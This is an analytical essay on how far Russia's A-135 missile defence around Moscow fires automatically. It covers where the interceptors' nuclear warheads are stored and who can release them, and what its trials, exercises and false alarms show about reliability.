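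Even the original wording might not settle the matter, because Russian specialists do not always keep the two words apart. Gavrilin writes of "large automatic systems" spread over wide areas, but in the same passage mentions a corps headquarters responsible for operating them and using them in combat. Smirnov also lists "automatic control systems" among the technologies the new troops needed. "Automatic control" is also the Russian name for the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, such as keeping an antenna pointed at a moving object, so an engineer can use the phrase without referring to firing decisions. The noun *avtomatizatsiya*, which Ostapenko used about Argun, covers both adjectives.

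The English reports seem to mistranslate other technical terms too. The "homing system" that Sputnik attributes to Cheburin does not fit the A-135's interceptors. Missilery.info says that radio commands from the ground steer both types, as does the military outlet Defense Express, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Cheburin probably said *navedenie*, "guidance", and the translator took it for *samonavedenie*, "homing". TASS reports that Tagiyev's crews practise how to "change coordinates", which makes little sense. Radar crews measure coordinates, and the translator may have misread *izmerenie*, "measuring", as *izmenenie*, "changing", which differs by one letter.

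This kind of doubt does not undermine Cheburin's remark about the brain. Whichever adjective he used, a person's slowness would not be a reason to have a person do the sorting with a computer's help. It is unclear how much of the system he meant to include.

### Which decisions the statements cover

The table sets the three officers' statements against the five points at which a person could act.

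| Point | Cheburin, January 2016 | Tagiyev, January 2017 | Grabchuk, undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the warhead | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Enabling order | Nothing | Nothing explicit | Unclear: target data arrive and the combat cycle begins |
| Choosing targets | Computer | Computer | Starts early, with constant revision; he doesn't say by whom |
| Approving each shot | Computer, if "the whole system" includes the launch | Computer, by implication | Nothing |
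| Stopping a shot | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The officers are clearest about target selection. Cheburin and Tagiyev both say that the computer chooses the targets. The designers had wanted this since the 1960s.

On whether a person approves each shot, Tagiyev's list is slightly stronger evidence than Cheburin's general phrase. The list includes interception and destruction, which can't happen without a launch, so the launch is presumably automatic too. But a crew member would also call a system automatic if an officer pressed a button to accept the computer's whole plan and the computer then fired 20 interceptors at the right moments, even though the officer had approved the plan.

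It is easiest to read too much into the English wording where it concerns the enabling order. Taken literally, Grabchuk's sequence has the defence starting its combat cycle when the target data arrive, with no officer in between. But a "combat cycle" could begin with the radar turning to look in the right direction, and the order to fire could come several minutes later. Grabchuk was explaining to newspaper readers how the parts of the system fit together, and people giving such explanations tend to leave out their own role.

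An older description by the journalist Anna Politkovskaya, in *A Blow to the Head* (1998), has the same gap. She wrote that information about a launch goes from a warning radar at Baranovichi, in Belarus, to the A-135's "command-computer post", which controls the interceptor silos. The post's name refers to both a commander and a computer, but she did not specify which made the final decision. She may also have described a plan, because she wrote that the Baranovichi radar was working in early 1995, whereas Gavrilin dates the end of its state trials to 2002.

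Gavrilin adds that the warning system exists to inform the leaders of the country and the armed forces so that they can make decisions, above all whether to strike back before the enemy's missiles land. The people with the authority to enable the A-135 should therefore learn of an attack at about the same time as its crew. That makes an order from above feasible and fits what the general told Weitz, but it doesn't prove that the rules require one.

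Sputnik also reports Cheburin as saying that the Don-2N can find and destroy an incoming warhead without targeting information. Like the other accounts of an autonomous radar, this most likely means that the radar can search by itself, since he had said two months earlier that the defence is directly linked to the warning system.

None of the three officers mentions a way to stop a shot. A cancel switch would be odd to bring up in an interview about how quickly the system reacts, so the omission is only weak evidence that the command post lacks one.

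Only the general who spoke to Weitz mentioned a human decision and automatic operation in the same sentence. His account is consistent with everything Cheburin and Tagiyev said. It is also consistent with a standing authorisation, because he did not say when the authorisation comes or how long it lasts.

### The speakers' knowledge and their interests

Cheburin was very well placed to know the rules, because his division operated the system and he would have received any order to fire or passed it on. Grabchuk held a higher post in the same organisation. TASS describes Tagiyev only as a representative of the Aerospace Forces, so he may have been repeating a briefing. That would explain why two officers gave such similar accounts on the same radio station a year apart. Tagiyev's statement is better evidence that the service usually used the phrase "automatic mode" to describe the A-135 than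 that a second expert had independently reached the same view.

All three were also promoting the system. Cheburin said that his was the only system in the world able to intercept any ballistic missile from any direction. Tagiyev promised Moscow "guaranteed protection", with a probability of interception close to 100 per cent. Zimin, who had helped to design the radar and no longer depended on the defence industry, thought that one target more than the system could handle would be enough to destroy the city. An officer who exaggerates how well his system works may also exaggerate how quickly and independently it works, since speed is a selling point. He also has a military reason to exaggerate, because an enemy who believes that the defence will react without waiting for orders has less to gain from a surprise attack on the people who give them.

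This interest gives more reason to doubt that the whole system is automatic than that a computer sorts the targets. Engineers with nothing to sell support the claim about sorting, and physics makes it hard to doubt. The broader claim has no such support, and it is the part an enthusiastic speaker would be most likely to exaggerate.

A serving colonel could not have explained the authorisation procedure on the radio without revealing a secret. He would have kept quiet whether the rules require an order from the General Staff for each attack or allow the duty crew to fire on a standing permission, so his silence about orders is not evidence for either arrangement.

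In these reports, Cheburin, Tagiyev and Grabchuk all leave out that the A-135's interceptors were designed to carry nuclear warheads, although this is no secret. Someone who knew only the interviews would picture a very fast air defence missile and think automatic firing sensible. The alarming version of the claim combines the officers' remarks with the nuclear warheads, but some of the radar's developers told *Popular Mechanics* in 2002 that interceptors with nuclear warheads were not on duty.

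The builders' motives may have shaped their accounts. Ostapenko believed that officials had wrecked Argun to favour the A-135, and he called this a crime against the state. He had good reason to present his lost system as ahead of its time, so his "full automation" may be an optimistic description of the design. Zimin's motive, if he had one, was the opposite. He had left the industry for a successful business and may have enjoyed saying that the old work was pointless.

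### How the claim spread

Colonel Cheburin is the only source for four English-language articles that readers may mistake for the accounts of several witnesses. Sputnik produced three reports from his interviews within about three months, and SpaceWar's *"Impenetrable Shield" protects Moscow from Ballistic Missile threats* (2015) reprinted one of them a day after it appeared. Only Sputnik's January 2016 report includes the statement about the human brain.

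Headline writers then changed the emphasis. Cheburin had spoken about the limits of the human brain, but Sputnik's headline described the missile defence as having a "Super Brain". The headline also said the interceptors lock on to a target "in seconds", where the colonel had said a fraction of a second. Another Sputnik report understates the interceptors' speed, putting it at twice that of a bullet. At the 5.5 kilometres a second that Missilery.info gives, they would fly more than five times as fast as most rifle bullets. These look like mistakes made in a hurry, and they are a reason not to base an argument on a single English adjective.

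DefenceTalk also leaves the most useful detail of Grabchuk's interview until late in its article. It opens by stating that Moscow's defences would intercept and destroy enemy missiles in less than a minute, and only much further down gives "several dozen minutes" for the whole operation. Someone who read only the opening would conclude that no human could take part, but the full account leaves time for a decision before the last minute begins.

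General news sites may repeat such statements without naming the speaker. The Vietnamese site Soha, in *Nga luôn ở "tốp đầu" khi có hệ thống phòng không*, writes that the time for an interception is so short that data processing must be fully automated and decisions almost instantaneous, but it names no officer or engineer as the source. The article is about the A-235, which it describes as on combat duty since 2019, although Kristensen and colleagues found no sign that the system had entered service. The claim may come from Cheburin's interview, or a journalist may have worked it out from the speed of the missiles. Either way, it is an inference about what such a system would need, not testimony about how Russian crews operate the A-135.

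## Where the nuclear warheads are and who can release them

How much people must do before the A-135 can detonate a nuclear warhead automatically depends on where Russia keeps the warheads. If they are in a depot, people must first drive them to the silos and mount them on the missiles. If they are already mounted, the system may need only an enabling order before its computer can detonate one above Moscow.

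### The evidence for separate storage

The most specific account comes from Podvig, who wrote in 2017 that the interceptors reportedly stand in their silos without nuclear warheads. If so, he reasoned, Russia would normally keep the warheads at Borovsk-1, a storage facility about 80 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Technicians would install them in a "threatening period", the Russian military term for a time of tension before a war. For the report that the missiles stand without warheads, Podvig cites a 2011 article by Alexander Stukalin in *Moscow Defense Brief* but does not repeat its evidence. He gives no source for the use of Borovsk-1.

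In 2012 he had also written that all the available evidence suggested the warheads were in storage, again without listing that evidence. He already knew Stukalin's article then and recommended it to his readers, so his two assessments may well have the same origin.

An older hint dates from 2002, when the Russian *Popular Mechanics* reported the opinion of the Don-2N radar's developers that interceptors with thermonuclear warheads were not on duty at that time. The magazine did not name these developers, and radar engineers don't need to know where the army keeps its warheads, though they may have heard it from the crews. They may also have meant only the long-range 51T6, which had a much larger charge and was about to leave service. But the magazine describes all the A-135's interceptors as having had thermonuclear warheads, so its writer evidently took the remark to cover both types.

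The claim that somebody decided in the 1990s to remove the warheads has the weakest support. It appears in a reader's comment in a 2012 online discussion, without a document, an exact date or the decision-maker's name. It fits the public disagreement of February 1998, when Yakovlev implied that Moscow's nuclear umbrella was closed and Sergeev denied that there was one. Warheads in a depot would explain both statements, but so would interceptors that had never gone on alert.

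Estimates of Russia's whole arsenal agree with Podvig. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates, in a note to its table for 2026, that the 53T6's warheads are normally in central storage. Kristensen and colleagues, who compiled the table, have seen no sign that Russia mounts warheads on any of its non-strategic launchers in normal circumstances. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites both the Russian government and Western intelligence for the same practice. According to its yearbook, warheads in central storage need some preparation before use, such as installing certain components and loading the warheads on to launchers. *Lock Them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017) also treats peacetime storage as current practice in Europe, and proposes a binding, verifiable agreement to make it permanent.

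These sources are not fully independent, because Kristensen and Korda wrote both SIPRI's tables and the Bulletin's. The general rule also covers the A-135 only if Russia counts its interceptors as non-strategic weapons. Western analysts do, but the A-135 is a strategic missile defence, and Russian officials may not have had it in mind when they spoke of non-strategic warheads. The only public evidence about the interceptors themselves comes from Stukalin's article and the unnamed radar developers. It makes separate storage more likely than not, but does not establish it.

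### What storage would cost the defence

The A-135's purpose is a reason to doubt that Russia would store the warheads apart from the interceptors. According to Air Recognition, Soviet designers concluded around 1970 that they could not stop a massive strike, so they settled for defending the capital against single, accidental or provocative launches, and against small groups of missiles from third countries or from a submarine outside anyone's control. An accidental launch would not be preceded by a threatening period. At 40 kilometres an hour, a convoy would need two hours to cover 80 kilometres, about four times as long as an intercontinental missile takes to reach Moscow. Warheads stored at Borovsk-1 would therefore arrive too late to stop an accidental launch, one of the small attacks that the A-135 had the best chance of stopping.

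Podvig accepts that keeping the warheads in storage undermines the defence, and infers that Russia has little confidence in the system anyway. Russia may also store them because it fears an accident. UNIAN reports that homes stand almost against the boundaries of some interceptor sites. A government might consider an accident with a warhead there more likely than a stray missile from abroad.

The war in Ukraine has added to that danger, since Ukrainian drones now reach the Moscow region. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has moved most of its strategic bombers away from one base because of drones, and may intend to store fewer weapons there. A silo protects its missile much better than an open airfield protects a bomber, but a convoy carrying warheads to the silos would not have that protection.

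The war could also have led Russia to mount the warheads. The estimates that they are in storage apply to normal circumstances, and it is unclear whether Russian planners consider the present normal. In December 2024 President Putin told the Defence Ministry's board that it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether he meant the launchers or their warheads.

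### Warheads assigned and warheads mounted

Two press accounts from June 2026 describe the interceptors as nuclear-armed and explain why Soviet designers chose nuclear warheads, but neither mentions warhead storage. Khomenko writes in *Inside Moscow's A-135 Missile Shield, a Soviet-Era System Armed With Nuclear Interceptors* that the sites may house dozens of missiles ready to launch. UNIAN says that both types of interceptor use nuclear warheads. The two articles retell one analysis by Defense Express, so they are effectively a single source.

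Such descriptions can be consistent with the warheads being stored separately. Kristensen and colleagues call the 53T6 "nuclear-tipped" in their text, but their table lists its warheads as stored in a depot. Writers commonly use the phrase for any missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, even when the warhead is not fitted.

The published numbers are also for assigned warheads, meaning those the military has set aside for a type of missile. The Bulletin estimates 68 for the 53T6, 39 for coastal defence missiles and about 200 for air defence. These add up to 307, the same total as SIPRI's. The figure of 68 assumes one warhead per launcher, so it would be the same if Russia had dismantled a third of these warheads or had never built one for every silo. There is better evidence that some exist, because the US State Department includes warheads for anti-ballistic missile systems in its description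 of Russia's non-strategic stockpile, though it gives no separate figure for them.

### Ten kilotons or a megaton

Most sources give the 53T6 a yield of 10 kilotons, and Air Recognition says "several kilotons". *Popular Mechanics* gives 1 megaton, a hundred times the usual figure, for the A-135's interceptors in general, probably because it applied the yield of the long-range 51T6 to both types. The magazine cites an estimate by the American physicist Ralph Lapp that a one-megaton burst would destroy a warhead within about 2 kilometres if the warhead had no protection against soft X-rays. That is possible in space, where the 51T6 operated. At an altitude of 30 kilometres, where the 53T6 works, the air would absorb soft X-rays long before they had travelled 2 kilometres.

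The 53T6 would not need a megaton warhead either. In the 1982 test, one passed about 50 metres from its target. UNIAN gives a fireball diameter of 336 metres for 10 kilotons, so a 10-kiloton fireball would have reached more than three times that far. UNIAN also gives a diameter of about 3.3 kilometres for 3 megatons, and *Popular Mechanics* gives 2.2 kilometres for 1 megaton. All three figures roughly fit the same rule, in which the diameter grows with the yield to the power of 0.4, so the sources agree on fireball size and disagree only about which warhead the missile carries.

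The yield of the long-range missile, the 51T6, is much less certain. UNIAN's figures range from 10 kilotons to 3 megatons, which suggests that Defense Express relied on guesses rather than a document.

### Whether the 53T6 could use a conventional warhead

With a conventional warhead, the 53T6 could stay armed all year, and a mistaken launch would scatter debris instead of causing a nuclear explosion. Automatic firing would then be about as alarming as in an ordinary air defence system.

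Soviet engineers had explored this in the test launches of 1989 and 1990. More recently, a source in the Russian defence industry claimed that better guidance had made it possible to arm the 53T6 with a high-explosive fragmentation warhead, which would help against "hypothetical terrorist missile attacks". Air Recognition carries this claim from the Russian news site Gazeta.ru, by way of TASS. Its article says in one place that the warhead is in development and in another that work has stopped for lack of money, so the deployed missiles probably don't have it.

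Podvig thought in 2012 that the A-135 could not intercept missiles by conventional means without a thorough redesign of its interceptors, radar and software. In his 2017 paper he added that Russian experts had long doubted whether any non-nuclear missile defence could be effective.

A rough calculation shows how much the chance of hitting a warhead with metal balls depends on accuracy. The modernised radar's error in elevation, 0.02 to 0.04 degrees, amounts to 14 to 28 metres at a range of 40 kilometres. Suppose a 53T6 could carry 16,000 balls, as the experimental V-1000 did in 1961, and spread them evenly over a disc with a radius of 25 metres. An incoming warhead half a metre across would meet 1.6 balls on average, which gives about an 80 per cent chance of at least one hit. If the disc needed a radius of 50 metres to allow for a wider miss, the average would fall to 0.4 balls and the chance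 to about 33 per cent. One ball might not stop a warhead built to survive re-entry, and the interceptor would have to time the release to within a thousandth of a second.

A conventional 53T6 could therefore conceivably be used against a single missile without decoys. It would work poorly against a warhead hidden among decoys, because the fragments would hit only what lay inside the disc. The nuclear version would thus still be necessary for attacks that gave an officer only seconds to think, while the conventional one would suit attacks in which he might have minutes.

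### Who would have to agree

The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry guards, maintains and transports Russia's nuclear warheads. If it holds the interceptors' warheads in a depot, the crews at the silos can't arm their missiles until someone with authority over both organisations orders the handover. That order is the first decision in the sequence leading to firing, and it may come days before an attack.

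Analysts believe that only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have the briefcases that can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the president's order needs the signature of one of the other two before Russia can launch any of them. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the briefcases send a code to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and that permission takes effect only when the code has come from at least two terminals.

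The rule about "any nuclear weapon" may not cover the 53T6, although its literal wording does. The rule comes from descriptions of how Russia would order a nuclear strike, and the A-135's crews belong to the Aerospace Forces, not the Strategic Rocket Forces. The Russian general who spoke to Weitz in 2011 said the General Staff authorises the A-135's use and did not mention the president. He may have meant that the General Staff passes on the president's decision, as it would for a strike. Or the General Staff may have its own authority over a weapon that explodes above Russia and does not attack another country's territory.

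Russia's published nuclear policy does not resolve this. The 2024 version lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack against Russia or its allies as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The A-135 is designed to respond to such an attack, so a president could release the interceptors and consider retaliation on the same warning. He could also release the interceptors first and take a few more minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

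A mounted warhead may also have a lock that opens only with a code, which would have to arrive before the final engagement because that may leave no more than about ten seconds for everything. The simplest way to send the code to dozens of missiles at five sites would be over the data network that already connects the silos to the command post. Once someone had entered the code there, the computer could send it out with the launch commands. The lock would prevent an unauthorised explosion, but it would not give anyone a second chance to judge the computer's choice of targets.

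### Authority given in advance

Before any attack began, a president or the General Staff could give a lower commander the authority to fire. The reason to do so is strongest if the attack is aimed at the leaders, because a crew without its own authority could be left waiting for an order from the people it was supposed to protect. Podvig considers defence against a decapitating strike, which is intended to destroy the leadership and its command centres, a plausible mission for Russian missile defence.

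Storing the warheads separately suggests tighter control, since a government that won't leave them with the missile crews in peacetime seems unlikely to let a colonel decide when to explode them. But it could keep strict custody until a crisis, then delegate wide authority once the warheads were on the missiles. The order to fit them might even include permission to fire, since the leaders would already have concluded that an attack was likely.

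Advance authority can also have limits. It could expire after a day, apply only when satellites and radars both indicate an attack, or allow firing only if the line to the General Staff has failed. An officer with such authority still has to decide whether an attack is real. If the rules instead let a signal from the warning system count as the order, no officer would make that judgement, and Russia would have delegated the decision to a machine. The word "delegated" could describe either arrangement.

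Cheburin, Tagiyev, Grabchuk and the general who spoke to Weitz did not say whether Russia has ever given such authority, who signs the order to fit the warheads, or what the crew may do if communications fail.

### From peacetime to a crisis

The table assumes that Russia does keep the warheads apart from the missiles.

| Situation | What people must still do before a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
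| Peacetime, warheads in the depot | Order the handover, transport and fit the warheads, give the enabling order and any separate nuclear release |
| Crisis, some warheads fitted | Give the enabling order and any separate release for the armed missiles |
| Crisis, all warheads fitted | The same, for every missile |
| All warheads fitted, enabling order and release in force | Nothing, unless the rules require approval of each shot |

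Moving the warheads out of the depot is slow and takes many people. If each of the five sites had one team and each missile took two hours, a site with 16 missiles would need 32 hours. Foreign satellites might see the convoys, and a foreign government might take them for preparations to attack. Leaders could also stop the move halfway or send the warheads back.

The later steps may not be visible. An enabling order could be given by telephone, and a silo looks the same from above whether or not such an order is in force. Once the warheads are on the missiles, that order is the last human check supported by public evidence, since the officers' statements suggest that the computer launches without anyone approving each shot.

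The person who gives the order depends on automation too. Ryabikhin writes that the builders of the missile attack warning system wanted to automate its messages as far as possible. They had planned a visual channel for the satellite network so that an operator could help evaluate what the sensors detected, but they later dropped it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion. A general deciding whether to enable the A-135 could still judge whether an attack was plausible, but he might have to rely on the computer alone to tell whether there was a missile at all.

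## What archive documents, trials and exercises show about reliability

A general who enables the A-135 takes two risks, that it may miss a real warhead and that it may fire at something harmless. Soviet planning papers and the system's test history are fairly informative about the first risk but much less so about the second, because few of the tests included situations in which the computer could have made that mistake.

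### What Soviet planners expected

According to the 1985 memo in the Katayev archive, the finished A-135 was expected to protect Moscow from a strike by one or two modern intercontinental missiles and up to 35 Pershing II-type missiles. The older system, in its modernised form, could stop a single missile from some directions and up to six Pershing IIs from West Germany.

The memo does not define "missile". Some intercontinental missiles of the time carried ten warheads, so two missiles could mean 20 warheads. Podvig thinks the writer meant only one or two complex ballistic targets, each a single warhead with its decoys. He allows that some of these targets might include a few warheads, since an attacker would aim many at Moscow and one nuclear burst could destroy several that arrived close together. The memo's entry for the planned A-235 supports his reading, because it gives that system's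 capacity in complex ballistic targets.

This reading would also explain the gap between two intercontinental missiles and 35 Pershing IIs. With the 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed, there would be nearly three for each Pershing II but at least 50 for each intercontinental missile. The planners presumably expected decoys to use up many of those 50, or the radar and computers to reach their limits before the interceptors ran out.

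These figures are forecasts, and the memo's completion date of 1987 was eight years too early. But the industry that presumably supplied the figures had little reason to understate them. Western estimates were higher. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the designers of Moscow's first system planned for an attack by six to eight intercontinental missiles. Treating that design goal as actual performance would have overrated the system several times over.

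### How American planners targeted the system

American officials also doubted that the defence would work. In 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that a "very small number of missiles" could probably overwhelm it with decoys and chaff, material that clutters a radar's picture. Even so, in early 1968 Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American land-based missiles, aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of its intercontinental force, at Soviet missile defences, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

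Hans Kristensen and two colleagues estimate that the 1968 plan used about 130 warheads with a combined yield of about 115 megatons. One warhead per site could have destroyed the sites, so the planners needed most of the others to overwhelm the interceptors. Kristensen thinks the plan probably grew to more than 200 warheads after the Soviet Union put its interceptors in silos and added the 53T6.

General Lee Butler, who led the command in 1991, wrote that he "could hardly believe" his briefing on these plans. According to Bruce Blair, a former officer of the command, the planners had by then assigned 69 warheads to the Don-2N radar alone. That is one more than the number of 53T6 interceptors, which may be a coincidence.

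The size of the attack does not mean that the planners thought the defence effective. The National Security Archive infers that they did not trust decoys enough to release the missiles for other targets. In public, the Pentagon was dismissive of the defence. A senior official told Congress in 1987 that a small number of Minuteman missiles with decoys and chaff could penetrate it. *Soviet Military Power*, a 1989 Pentagon report, concluded that an attacker could saturate the 100 interceptors and that the single radar was highly vulnerable.

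The targeting also made the defence less useful to the people it was meant to protect, because in a full-scale war a system that could stop one or two missiles would have drawn dozens of extra warheads to the outskirts of Moscow.

### The acceptance trials

From March to October 1987, the Soviet military tested a prototype of the A-135, called Amur, at the Sary Shagan range. The Defence Ministry then refused to accept the system and returned it to industry for more work. Tests against Pershing II-type warheads that year reportedly went well, so the prototype may have coped with the easier targets and had trouble elsewhere.

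A second series of tests followed in 1989. In 1990 the military accepted the A-135 for "pilot joint operations", in which engineers from industry ran the equipment together with soldiers. Trial duty began in 1991, and full combat duty in 1995.

The trials tested whether the radar, computers and interceptors worked together. Those present must have learned what the crew and the computer each did, but published accounts leave this out. The joint operation shows that experts still supervised the equipment in 1990, but not whether they or the soldiers could stop a launch.

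A 1963 treaty barred the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so the trials could not include a nuclear explosion at the height where the 53T6 is meant to work. Engineers have had to calculate how the radar would perform after the first interceptor exploded.

### Interceptor launches since 2017

Russia has kept launching interceptors at Sary Shagan. A 53T6 launch in October 2007 was reportedly the 42nd since 1983. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2017) reports that a modernised version, the PRS-1M, hit a mock target in November 2017. A later DFRLab article reports that it did so again in cold weather on 12 February 2018. Andrei Prikhodko, a senior air and missile defence officer, claimed that the missile's range, precision and service life were much better than those of existing weapons, according to CSIS's *Russia Tests New Anti-Ballistic Missile Interceptor* (2018).

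More launches followed in 2018, and in June 2019 the military showed the launch of a missile it did not name, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tests New Missile Defense System, Military Says* (2019). There were at least two more launches in late 2020 and two in 2021.

The targets in these tests may not have been physical objects. Shaikh, in *Russia Tests Upgraded A-135 ABM System*, quotes Prikhodko as saying in April 2018 that the system engaged "the conventional target at the assigned time". Other English reports call the target "mock" or "notional". All three terms probably translate the Russian *uslovnaya tsel*, an imaginary target, which can be a point in the sky a computer has chosen. Reaching that point on time shows that the engine, steering and radio link work. It doesn't require the computer to pick out a warhead among decoys, or anyone to judge whether an attack is real.

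DefenceTalk reports that one such launch was meant to confirm the characteristics of interceptors already in service. A joint crew from the range, the armed forces and industry carried it out under a general's supervision. People therefore controlled that test closely, as is normal on a range.

Video of the September 2021 launch appears to show the interceptor breaking up at a fairly low altitude. The breakup could have been planned, or a safety system could have destroyed the missile. If it was a safety system, at least some test missiles can be stopped after launch. Engineers often fit such systems only for tests, so the missiles around Moscow may not have them.

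The launches are weak evidence of reliability, because a ministry that announced only its successes would publish the same record even if the new missile were much less reliable. DFRLab, however, took the publicity for the first two tests as a sign that the missile was a success.

### Tracking small spheres in orbit

The Don-2N's best-known achievement came in ODERACS, an American experiment to calibrate radars that observe space debris. On 9 February 1994 the space shuttle *Discovery* released six metal spheres, two each of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres in diameter, according to Jonathan's Space Report (1994). Viktor Sloka, the Don-2N's chief designer, told the Russian *Popular Mechanics* that every participating radar found the 15-centimetre spheres and three found the 10-centimetre ones. He said only the Don-2N found the two smallest and worked out their paths.

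Sloka's claim that no other radar saw the smallest spheres is doubtful. According to Astronautix, the 1994 flight was meant to calibrate Haystack, an American radar, and it would have been odd to use spheres that Haystack could not see. MIT News reports that a later shuttle flight carried another sphere of about 5 centimetres to help Haystack and other radars around the world. Sloka may have meant only the radars whose results he knew.

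Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the Don-2N is very sensitive. But the spheres followed predictable orbits, and the radar did not have to overcome jamming or distinguish them from warheads. In a battle, greater sensitivity can make it harder to pick out warheads, because the radar also detects more debris. The experiment involved no interceptors, so it provided no evidence about who decides to fire.

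### Crew drills and real launches

Exercises are more relevant to the question of human control, because crews practise their own part in them. In 2016, air and missile defence units around Moscow practised spotting, tracking and "destroying" hundreds of imaginary aircraft and missiles, according to SpaceDaily. In January 2018, the Don-2N's crew rehearsed repelling a massive nuclear strike, according to a television report cited by Military Review. The A-135 could not have repelled such a strike, according to the figures in the 1985 memo. The number of simulated kills depends on what the programmers assumed about decoys and accuracy, so it can't confirm the system's performance.

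Published reports of drills leave out who enabled the system, whether an officer approved the computer's plan and what happened if he refused. These details could reveal a great deal about how the system is controlled.

In 2016 the Don-2N's crew also registered nearly a dozen real launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and nobody fired an interceptor at them. That is mildly reassuring, but it has several possible explanations, including that nobody had enabled the system or that its computer had calculated that the missiles would land far from Moscow.

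### False alarms and software faults

There appears to be no publicly documented case of the A-35 or A-135 firing, or starting to fire, at a harmless object. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes none. He says the record is fragmentary and supported by almost no documents, but he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

The closest thing to a false engagement was an incorrect news report. On 25 January 1995, Russian warning radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. The news agency Interfax reported that the missile defence system had intercepted it, but withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defence in that region.

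Two possible faults involve the A-135's own radars. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, describes a false launch warning in 2012 that arose from mismatched combat programs at the radar stations in Balkhash and Sofrino, where the Don-2N is located. It also describes false information from the Dunay-3U radar in August 2015, which the crews were not ready to handle together. The list is a poor source. It is apparently machine-translated, and it renders what is probably the Russian abbreviation for aerospace defence as "East Kazakhstan". Both incidents were false warnings, and nothing in the list suggests that the A-135 prepared to fire.

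An older incident shows how training could cause a false engagement. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar station ran its combat computer in training mode to prepare for, or entertain, a visiting Party official. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received the simulated Chinese attack as a real warning. According to Podvig, the warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The A-135's crews also train often, so they depend on simulated targets being kept reliably separate from real ones.

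People have also stopped errors that machines passed on. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one centre obeyed. Staff at the others recognised the mistake, which a computer programmed to follow valid orders would probably not have done.

### What a nuclear burst would do below

In a passage about one-megaton interceptors, the Russian *Popular Mechanics* published an estimate that a low-altitude burst would immediately kill up to 10 per cent of Moscow's population, or up to a million people in a city of about ten million. By the same estimate, the electromagnetic pulse would knock out the region's power systems, wired communications and military control channels, and plutonium would contaminate 200 square kilometres.

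The 53T6's 10-kiloton warhead has a hundredth of that yield. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage scales with the cube root of the yield, so its blast would reach about 1/4.6 as far and cover about 1/22 of the area. If the burst height were reduced to match and deaths fell in proportion to the area, a low burst would kill nearly 50,000 people. This could happen only if the warhead exploded far too early, which its designers presumably tried to prevent.

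An explosion at the intended height of about 30 kilometres would do much less direct harm. If 40 per cent of the energy became heat and light and the air absorbed none of it, the ground below would receive about 1.5 kilojoules per square metre, which is what bright sunshine delivers in a second and a half. A mild skin burn takes roughly 50 times as much. People looking towards the flash could still injure their eyes. The air would stop almost all the direct nuclear radiation, and the blast would be weak by the time it reached the ground.

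The electromagnetic pulse is harder to scale down because it does not weaken in proportion to the yield. Specialists often treat 30 kilometres as roughly the lowest altitude from which a burst produces a strong pulse over a wide area. A 53T6 burst would therefore be a borderline case, probably causing less damage than in the megaton estimate but still able to disrupt electronics. The amount of plutonium depends mainly on the warhead's design. Plutonium released at 30 kilometres would spread thinly over a huge area instead of contaminating one district heavily. Firing many interceptors would multiply all these effects.

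The bursts could also blind the Don-2N. A 10-kiloton fireball 336 metres across and 40 kilometres away fills about half a degree of the sky, twice the width of the radar's beam, and the electrically charged air around it extends further. An officer deciding whether to stop the later shots might therefore have a poorer radar picture than before the first shot.

More dangerously, commanders could mistake the burst for an enemy attack. Podvig writes that Soviet procedure relied on nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm a suspected attack before leaders ordered retaliation. If a false warning triggered the A-135, the explosions of its interceptors could seem to confirm the warning, and their electromagnetic pulse could interfere with the telephone calls needed to correct the mistake.

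Several things make this less likely. The A-135's crew would know that they had fired, and sensors might distinguish a small burst at 30 kilometres from a warhead exploding on its target. Retaliation was also not automatic, and Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

### Weighing a miss against a mistaken shot

If a commander lets the computer fire on weaker evidence, it is less likely to fail to fire at a warhead but more likely to fire at something harmless. How much of that risk the commander should accept depends on how much damage the defence can prevent.

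Suppose that firing would save S lives if the attack is real, and that the burst would kill B people in either case. If the attack is not real, the burst could also start a war, which adds an expected E deaths. Firing then saves lives on average only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds (B + E) ÷ (S + E).

The figures in the table are invented, and B is set at 1,000 lives. Against one missile, the defence has an even chance of saving a million people, so S is 500,000. Against a massed attack, it saves only 2,000, because other warheads destroy the city anyway. In the last column, a mistaken burst is assumed to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, so E is 100,000.

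| Attack | Required probability, no risk of war | Required probability, with risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| One missile | 0.2% | 17% |
| Massed attack | 50% | 99% |

If firing brings a large benefit and no risk of war, even a weak suspicion justifies it. Firing is much harder to justify if the benefit is small or there is a slight risk of war. The Soviet estimate of one or two missiles therefore weakens the case for a computer that fires on little evidence. Planners could object that the risk of war is much lower than one in a thousand, since Russia would recognise its own interceptors. If they are right, the middle column is a closer match, and automatic firing at a single missile looks far more reasonable there.

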